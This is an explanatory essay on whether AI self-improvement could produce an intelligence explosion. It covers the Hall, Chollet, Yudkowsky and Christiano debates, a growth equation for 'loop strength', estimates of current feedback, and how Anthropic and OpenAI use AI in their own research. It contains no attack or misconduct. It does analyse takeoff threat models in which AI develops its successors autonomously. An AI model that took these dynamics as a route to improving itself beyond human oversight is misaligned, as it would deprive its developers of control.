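Chip designers have been running Engelbart's loop for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers laid it out largely by hand. A large modern chip has tens of billions. Engineers now write code that describes what the chip should do, and software turns that code into circuits, places and connects them, and simulates the result before anyone manufactures it. This takes a lot of computing power, which comes from the previous generation of chips. The faster those chips are, the more designs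 engineers can test for the next generation.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research this progress took in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start, so the growth produced by a given amount of research fell by nearly 7% a year. The economists also found that research had become less productive in other fields, including farming and medicine.

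An 18-fold rise over that period means each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its research effort at the level of the early 1970s, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the eleventh would have taken nearly eight. Twenty doublings would have taken about 190 years instead of 40.

The researchers' productivity fell even though the loop gave them better computers every year, and it might have fallen much more without that help. The loop wasn't strong enough to keep the pace steady by itself. The industry made up the difference by spending more on research, so from outside the technology seemed to improve at a constant rate.

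### Has the explosion already started?

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, thought the history of science showed that a machine could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers disagreed and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) explains in *Self-improving AI* that they had good reason. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of open-ended learning researchers wanted, appeared to work well at first but then stalled. Animals are also limited in what they can learn, and nobody has seen an individual person's intelligence grow exponentially.

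Hall replied that the scientific community doesn't seem to have such a ceiling. A scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but others carry on the work, and over the centuries they have learned things no one could have grasped alone. Science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend. Hall argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the whole scientific community.

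This is a reasonable argument that self-improvement needn't stop at some fixed level. It's a weaker argument about speed, because the scientific community has grown enormously. If science in general followed the same pattern as chip research, the exponential trend depended partly on a supply of new scientists.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, drew the opposite conclusion in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. In his summary of the essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that our environment now limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. A more intelligent brain would therefore still have to work with the same libraries, laboratories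 and colleagues.

In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". But he says that when you improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck. He believes this has happened in science, where progress has been roughly linear despite an exponential increase in resources.

Hall and Chollet disagree less about the past than they seem to. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, progress is exponential when you count transistors and linear when you count doublings. Neither description involves a growth rate that keeps rising, which is what people usually fear from an intelligence explosion.

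Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an intelligence explosion had already been under way for decades and looked like ordinary economic growth. Computers and mobile phones changed the world, but you can't tell from a graph of economic output when they arrived, because people improved and adopted them gradually. Karpathy expects AI to blend into the same curve.

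The curve is smooth, but output may not show what is happening inside a laboratory, a problem that Christiano's measure of takeoff shares. Growth also hasn't been steady over longer periods. It sped up when people took up farming and again when they took up industry, and Robin Hanson based his forecast of a world economy that doubles in weeks on those earlier changes. So even if AI belongs to the same long process, it could still make growth speed up again.

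### The brain that stayed the same

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. He thought many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention leading to others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine led to railways.

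Yudkowsky replied that all these loops left out the most important part. People improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but the brains that did the improving stayed much the same. An AI that improved AI would be improving the thing that does the research. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of takeoff, he says that people can't access their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies.

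He exaggerates the contrast a little. Reading, arithmetic and the scientific method all changed how people think, which is why Engelbart included language and training in the system he wanted to improve. An AI's access to itself may also be less useful than it sounds, because today's models consist mostly of billions of learned numbers that nobody fully understands. Part of the contrast still holds, because education doesn't make neurons fire faster and a company can't copy its best engineer a thousand times.

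The chip figures show how much this could matter. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their number stays the same, and they think twice as fast each time chips double. The first doubling takes two years. The second needs 14% more research, but the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes about 14 months. The third takes about eight months, and the intervals keep shrinking so that, in theory, infinitely many doublings happen within five years. Research still gets harder at the same rate as before, but the doublings accelerate because the researchers speed up along with the chips.

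Something would prevent infinitely many doublings, and Chollet's bottlenecks are a good candidate. If no doubling can take less than a year, because companies have to build and test new factories, then twenty doublings take about 21 years. That is much faster than the 40 years the industry actually needed, and the industry wouldn't have to hire anyone. But it isn't an explosion, and the AI researchers would waste most of their extra speed waiting for the factories.

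So we can't tell from the historical record how fast AI would improve itself, even if we accept that ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how much more a mind would improve if it used its gains to improve itself again, and treats the question as open. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. Natural selection needed relatively few genetic changes to turn an ape's brain into one that could eventually build a nuclear power plant, so he infers that a small improvement in design can sometimes bring an enormous increase in ability.

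### Could one machine replace a civilisation?

Yudkowsky also answered Chollet directly in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet had said that "general" intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. If every mind is specialised, a machine that is good at designing AI might be useless at everything else that progress depends on.

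Yudkowsky's answer uses a biased coin. Suppose you know nothing about the coin's bias and have seen M heads and N tails. Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next toss will be heads as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Whatever the coin's true bias is, the estimate approaches it as tosses accumulate. Always predicting a 73% chance of heads does slightly better than Laplace's rule if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but does badly if it doesn't.

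But a person would notice that a coin was alternating between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule can't detect that pattern. People are therefore more general than the rule, and some other learner could be more general than people. The theorem gives equal weight to every imaginable universe, including all the ones where the past can't be used to predict the future, and we don't live in one of those. So Yudkowsky is right that the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being better than people at nearly everything that matters in our universe.

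Yudkowsky uses the board game Go to answer the claim that intelligence lies in civilisation. Human players learn from each other and from a huge collection of past games, and even the most talented person couldn't reinvent all of that knowledge alone. The program AlphaGo started from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any person. Yudkowsky adds that civilisation must have taught itself in a similar way, since it had no outside teacher.

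Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules are fixed, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and it's always clear who won. An AI testing a new kind of transistor may have to wait for someone to make it. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asks why we should assume a sharp distinction between Go and more general problems. Perhaps there isn't one, but the time and effort needed to find out whether you were right vary enormously. Yudkowsky argues only that Chollet's reasons for ruling out an intelligence explosion are bad, not that one will happen, and he mostly succeeds.

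### Would a mediocre self-improver come first?

Even if AI eventually breaks with the old pattern, it may not do so all at once. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it's usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one first. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should exist before one that is great at it. If he is right, there should be an intermediate stage, similar to Licklider's interim, in which AI contributes to research while people still do much of the work.

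Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier, weaker systems but doubts that they will matter or last long. He gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. A reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before one that could. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. Yudkowsky points out that 0.999 and 1.001 therefore lead to completely different outcomes, even though they are almost the same number.

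This is a weakness in Christiano's argument, because a small change in an AI's abilities could have a large effect if it moved the loop past such a threshold. But the effect takes time. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to 0.999 further improvements of the same size in one process and 1.001 in another. After ten rounds, the two processes are only 2% apart. After 10,000 rounds, the first has almost vanished and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. A reactor gets through its rounds very quickly, but a laboratory that needed three months for each round would take two and a half years to complete ten and 2,500 years to complete 10,000.

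So a threshold makes takeoff sudden only if the loop's rounds are very short or its strength is well above 1. With 1.5 further improvements per round, the process grows almost 58-fold in ten rounds, and a laboratory would notice long before that. An AI might manage ten rounds in a working day if it could rewrite itself in an hour, but not if it depended on large training runs and new data centres.

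Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether the loop could suddenly get stronger. Yudkowsky's example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano thinks the example is misleading because evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could go undeveloped for a long time and then increase suddenly. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they will add whatever makes a system more useful as soon as they can, including the ability to improve AI if that is valuable.

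Christiano's explanation is plausible, but developers can only aim for what they know how to build. Yudkowsky replies that evolution produced people through small changes to apes, which suggests that there are designs where a small change adds abilities in many areas at once. Developers might also find one by accident. Hall had similarly wondered whether the threshold for unlimited self-improvement lies just above average human intelligence. He speculated that a very fast AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while an equally fast one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. But an IQ score is a poor way to describe an AI whose abilities are so uneven.

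Events since 2021 have fit Christiano's view better on the narrower question. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for only a month, or even an hour, before it became great, though he allowed that weaker systems might "hang around for a few years" and said that if GPT-3 counted as one, that period had already begun. AI companies have now used their models in AI research for much longer than a month, and two Anthropic authors wrote in June 2026 that AI wasn't yet developing its successors autonomously. An intermediate stage therefore exists, but it could still end abruptly if AI crosses a threshold, and the long wait so far doesn't do much to rule that out.

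How useful the old loop is as a guide depends on which parts of the work still need people. With a perfect computer, Licklider could have worked several times as fast, but he would still have had to do the 15% that only a person could do. AI companies are in the same position if they need people to choose the experiments and judge the results. If AI takes over that part too, the history of chip research is a poor guide to how fast the thinking will go, though still a good guide to how long it takes to build a factory.

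## When does a self-improving loop speed up, hold steady or fade?

Better AI speeds up AI research, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps speeding up. If it doesn't, AI may still make progress several times faster, but the speed eventually levels off or declines. Economists describe this with a short equation, and most estimates of the loop's strength are attempts to work out the values in that equation.

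### A model of the loop

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI. A simple version is:

dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵇ × (H × Sᵃ)ᶜ

S is the level of AI software. When S doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The left-hand side, dS/dt, is how fast S is rising. H is human research effort, which grows at a rate n. The other three letters describe how the loop works:

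- a is how far better AI adds to research. The total research input is H × Sᵃ, so if a is 0.5, a fourfold rise in S helps as much as twice the human effort.
- c is the return to research input. If c is 1, twice the input produces improvements twice as fast. It may well be lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- b is how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the percentage growth that the same input produces.

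Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes" and the shortage of easy ideas "fishing out", as Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He also points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, not intelligence. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent. AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, so the models may underestimate what it could do.

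Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the growth rate, g:

g = Hᶜ × Sᵃᶜ⁻ᵇ

Better software raises the growth rate through ac and lowers it through b. The loop strength, k, is the ratio ac/b. Suppose b and c are both 1 and S has just doubled. The company now needs twice the research input to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If a is 0.5, the better AI multiplies the input by about 1.4, and people have to supply another factor of 1.4. The AI supplies one of the two equal factors needed, so k is 0.5.

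The imaginary AI chip designers in the earlier example had a loop strength of about 5. Each doubling in chip speed doubled their research input, and the next doubling needed only about 14% more input than the last.

### What happens at each loop strength

Suppose human effort triples each year and b and c are both 1. Without any help from AI, software also triples each year.

If k is 0.5, the tripling of human effort still produces one tripling of software, but the better AI adds half a tripling, which leads to another quarter, then an eighth, and so on. These add up to two triplings, so software improves ninefold each year. If k is 0.8, the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... adds up to five triplings, or a 243-fold improvement each year.

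The same result follows from the equation. Growing human effort pushes the growth rate up by cn, and the difficulty that AI doesn't make up for pulls it down by (b − ac) × g. The growth rate is steady when these are equal, which happens at:

g = (cn/b) / (1 − k)

The first part, cn/b, is the rate at which software would grow without the loop. A loop strength of 0.5 doubles that rate, and 0.8 multiplies it by five. Neither case is a runaway, because the growth rate stays the same from year to year. But a steady 243-fold improvement every year would still give people little time to respond.

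This steady growth depends on human effort continuing to grow. If the company with k at 0.5 stopped adding researchers, it would still make progress, but its growth rate would keep falling, to 48% of the old rate after one year and 31% after two.

When k reaches 1, AI makes up for all of the extra difficulty and the formula no longer gives a steady rate. If k is exactly 1 and human effort is constant, software keeps growing at its current rate, and any increase in human effort makes it grow faster. If k is above 1, the growth rate rises even when human effort is constant.

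| Loop strength | Human effort constant | Human effort growing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth fades towards zero | Growth settles at a steady, higher rate |
| Exactly 1 | Growth holds at its present rate | Growth keeps speeding up |
| Above 1 | Growth keeps speeding up | Growth speeds up even sooner |

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a "reproduction number" to express a similar threshold, like the number of people each infected person infects. In its model, crossing the threshold depends on how easy improvements are to find as well as on how capable the AI is, so no particular level of capability marks the crossing. An unimpressive AI could cross it in a field with many easy improvements left, even if a brilliant one might not in a field that is nearly exhausted. Companies also learn from one another, so the loop could sustain itself across the industry even if it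 is too weak to do so inside any one company.

The equation treats a, b and c as fixed, but they almost certainly change. As AI takes over more of the research, a rises, and if AI runs into a bottleneck, a falls again. A company could therefore cross the threshold, speed up for a while, and drop back below it.

### What a doubling of speed can mean

If researchers found that AI software was improving twice as fast as it used to, the cause could be a one-off boost, a stable loop or the start of a runaway loop.

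In a one-off boost, an AI assistant doubles a company's research output only once. Its software improves twice as fast at first. This uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the rate of improvement drops to 1.2 times its old level after a year and 1.06 times after two. The company ends up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been, but it's no longer improving faster than before.

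With a loop strength of 0.5, the speed stays doubled for as long as human effort keeps growing. With a loop strength of 1, the speed triples every year because human effort does.

| Explanation | Speed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off boost | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| Stable loop, strength 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Self-sustaining loop, strength 1 | 2 times | 6 times | 18 times |

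The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. We can't tell from this estimate which of the three rows Anthropic is in, because the present speed is the same in all of them.

Watching the speed for longer would help but could also mislead people. If b and c were both 0.5 instead of 1, a one-off boost would take twice as long to fade, and after a year growth would still be 1.4 times as fast as before the boost. A stable loop also takes time to reach full speed. If its strength rose from zero to 0.5 overnight, growth would be 1.5 times as fast after one year and 1.8 times after two, which people could easily mistake for the start of a runaway.

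In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted so long. The equation supports this reasoning if such boosts fade within months. The reasoning is weaker if they take years to fade or the company keeps getting new ones.

There are good reasons to expect temporary boosts from AI. Cunningham and colleagues call them "growth spurts" and give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one free would only halve the total. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

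METR saw something like this when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. This is one optimisation problem, and the agents' curve comes from a single run, so it's only a hint about AI research in general.

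A capability index rises both because software improves and because developers use more computing power for training. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software efficiency triples each year and the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. If computing power keeps growing at that rate and the index starts rising twice as fast, software must be improving more than three times as fast as before. A stable loop that had contributed nothing earlier would need a strength of about 0.7 to produce that. A doubling of the index's growth rate is therefore stronger evidence of feedback than it first appears, though it's still compatible with all three explanations.

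### Can AI labour replace computing power?

The maximum value of a depends on which inputs AI research needs. Suppose AI did all the thinking on a fixed stock of chips. Software that was twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers, so if thinking were the only input, a would be 1 and the loop strength would be c/b.

Writers on the subject call this ratio r. The forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes a definition of r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down unless the supply of computing power grows, which is called a "software fizzle".

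Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought on a possible software explosion. These studies estimate that this progress doesn't sustain itself without additional feedback. In the equation, that means b is above zero, so ideas have been getting harder to find and sustaining progress takes more research. The studies don't settle whether AI could supply enough of it.

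Cunningham and colleagues' figures put r at about 1, right on the threshold, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But they also cite an estimate that software improves only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would make r about 0.4, and another that it improves tenfold when every stage of development is included, which would make r about 2.1. If these are the best available measurements, nobody can confidently say whether full automation would start a runaway, even if thinking were all that mattered.

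Researchers also have to test their ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget sensibly, that share also measures how useful extra labour is, so *a* would be about a third, and doubling the labour would raise research input by about 26%, not 100%. With *r* at 1, fully automating the thinking would then give a loop strength of only about a third.

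But *a* might not stay at a third as AI labour became plentiful. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, a company can use AI labour to get by with fewer experiments, for instance by planning each one more carefully, and *a* rises towards 1. If σ is below 1, there is soon nothing for extra labour to do, and *a* falls towards zero.

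Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips needn't stop an explosion. Their alternative model accounts for the need for bigger experiments as the leading AI models grow. With this model, they estimate σ at about 0, so extra thinking is almost useless without more chips.

The alternative model describes a real difficulty. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold. A company with a constant share of that capacity could therefore run 18% to 34% fewer full-scale experiments each year. It would have to learn more from small experiments, but some research suggests that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones.

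Cunningham and colleagues give a possible reason not to rely too heavily on that pattern. Companies have been using more and more computing power, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without the increase. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might find different improvements.

Whitfill and Wu admit that their data are limited, particularly on wages and on the computing power used for research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

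People can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI becoming more efficient at research tasks it can already do from AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. In its model, doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, as in Licklider's case, where a perfect computer would still have left him with 15% of the work.

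If people do half the research and the AI does its half instantly, the team works twice as fast as people alone. If better AI reduces the human share to a quarter, the team works four times as fast as people alone. So once the AI is fast enough, the loop depends almost entirely on how quickly the human share shrinks. If halving the human share took a fourfold rise in S, a would be 0.5, however efficient the AI became. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could lower a further.

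### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers.

The first is r, which they put at 1. They also estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, based on how scores have risen with training computing power. The loop then sustains itself if each extra ECI point adds at least 15% to research input.

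Their example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are one point apart. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the loop would be strong enough.

Nobody has measured the strength of the loop directly, so the paper gives a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. If the loop stayed that strong, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop.

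The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from people judging their own work, and making labour more productive doesn't make experiments cheaper. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28, though the survey wasn't limited to people at AI companies.

Other uncertainties make it more likely that the loop is above the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, and the loop was already above the threshold. The result also depends on r. If software improves tenfold each year, a point needs to add only about 7% to reach the threshold, so the 9% estimate is enough.

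So the calculation is much more useful for working out what to measure than for showing that the loop is safely below 1. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see several possible reasons for an acceleration to fade but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The estimate also leaves out economic loops. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop, so the combination can sustain itself even if neither would alone. If the software loop is 0.56, the economic loops would have to add at least 0.44. They work more slowly, because companies have to build data centres and find customers. Local opposition can also block construction,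 and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical about the loop. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he writes that it would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". In the equation, that is a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that less than a doubling of the loop's strength would be enough.

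Beliefs about uplift could explain most of this difference. If AI had raised research output by only 28% to 64% over those 16 ECI points, Cunningham and colleagues' method would also give a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The upper part of that range of output gains overlaps with the gains in METR's survey, so Naam's figure isn't extreme. But his figure would be hard to reconcile with a gain close to fourfold unless r were much lower than 1.

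Naam also argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. For OpenAI's internal research tasks, the equivalent task length was about 15 minutes, according to the company's records from the first seven months of 2026. Naam acknowledges that the tasks and models were different, but a gap of that size is a good reason not to estimate *a* from benchmark scores alone.

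The loop may still be improving AI despite the gap. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes data from after Naam's post, the estimated success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. His view is consistent with the equation, since k can stay below 1 even if AI improves itself autonomously.

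All these estimates predate METR's November 2026 findings. Eth and Davidson published theirs in March 2025, Whitfill and Wu in July 2025, and both Cunningham and colleagues and Naam in September 2026. Some of the data are older, such as the fourfold uplift from April 2026, and Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October. The estimates could have been right when they were made and already be too low.

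### How long each round takes

The equation assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next one. If k is above 1, this makes S reach infinity on a particular date. With k at 1.2, b and c at 1, and software tripling each year at the start, S would reach infinity after about four and a half years if human effort didn't grow.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. He argues that even as mathematics, it works only if you ignore how long feedback takes. Developers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for each round the generation time.

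Suppose every round takes six months. Only ten rounds fit into five years, and ten finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth could still keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity. If S started at 2 and each round squared it, S would have 309 digits after ten rounds.

To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for their total time to stay finite. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit. The amount each round adds matters much less, because adding the same fixed amount every time would be enough if the rounds shortened quickly enough.

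Ord thinks it's very unlikely that the rounds could get arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and finding better ways to train a model from scratch takes months. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so those gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training, but Ord says they don't suggest this could continue indefinitely.

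If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the growth rate could rise a lot and then hold steady. Suppose the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The rounds reach that minimum after 17 rounds, or a little over four years. If each round improves software by 50%, the software improves 2.25-fold a year at the start and about 130-fold a year once rounds take a month. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible, with growth eventually stopping when the AI reaches some ceiling on its abilities.

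So Ord's argument lowers the chance of an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense of reaching infinity in finite time, but not the chance of self-sustaining acceleration, because progress can keep speeding up for years before the generation time reaches its limit.

He also warns against reading too much into short-term measurements. If an AI's capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be speeding up, but that wouldn't show that capabilities were going to approach infinity. A loop strength above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but the loop strength could change. Ord therefore wants developers to track how long their rounds take, and suggests that governments might require them to report it.

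Progress can become dangerously fast without an explosion. Ord gives the example of AI research that permanently runs ten times as fast as people could manage alone, which would fit a decade of progress into every year. In the equation, a stable loop with a strength of 0.9 would eventually reach that speed.

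## What do AI systems now do in AI research, and what do people still do?

The loop's strength depends partly on which parts of AI research AI can do. Several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code, but no publicly described system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026).

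OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a company makes a model. The company builds a large computer, trains the model on an enormous amount of data, and then uses further techniques to bring out particular abilities. Researchers look for improvements at every stage, and each improvement goes from an idea to an experiment to a decision about whether to use it. AI's share of this work varies greatly from step to step, and so does the quality of the evidence about it.

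| Step | What AI does | What people do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggests next steps but does little high-level planning | Set the priorities | OpenAI's records of agent use, a test by Anthropic |
| Designing experiments | Can design a whole series once people have set the goal | Define the problem and the score | One Anthropic project |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Set goals and review the code | Anthropic's code records |
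| Running and reading experiments | Monitors runs and finds faults | Step in during longer tasks | OpenAI's records of agent use |
| Producing training data | Generates some of it | Hard to tell | A remark by an OpenAI researcher |
| Judging results | Checks code and scores routine work | Decide which results to trust | Company accounts, METR's review of Anthropic |
| Deciding what to train | No known independent role | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release | OpenAI's account |

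### Choosing a question and designing experiments

OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced between January and August 2026 into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents were doing more in every phase by August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

This could understate AI's part in planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program. If a researcher asks an agent which of three experiments to run, the answer may be one sentence, while the code for that experiment may be thousands of lines long.

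Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a more direct test of research judgement. The company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

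The comparison favored the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. It also tried 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview has the better idea 64% of the time in the first kind of moment and 20% in the second. If the two kinds are equally common, it has the better idea 42% of the time overall. It matches the researcher only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions are of the first kind. So the model could give a useful second opinion, but a researcher who always took its advice would probably have done worse, and nobody knows at the time which decisions are poor.

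AI does much better at designing experiments when people have already set the question. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

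The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people each working a forty-hour week would have put in about 80. But the 800 hours cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which a company could easily afford. The more important limitation is that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Many research questions don't come with a score, and inventing a good one can be most of the work. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. So even when agents score very high on a small version of a problem, people may still have to find out whether the answer is useful.

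### Writing the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The 80% probably understates Claude's share of the lines. Anthropic can't trace everything Claude writes, and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. But the figure covers production code in general, including code for Anthropic's products, so it doesn't measure AI R&D alone.

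Claude's share of the code is also a poor measure of how much people still do, because the total amount of code has grown so much. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day would now merge 800, and if Claude wrote 80% of them, the engineer would still write 160, more than before. In practice, people seem to be writing much less by hand, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

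Anthropic says engineers can now give Claude a goal without explaining how to reach it. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, when this would usually take two or three days.

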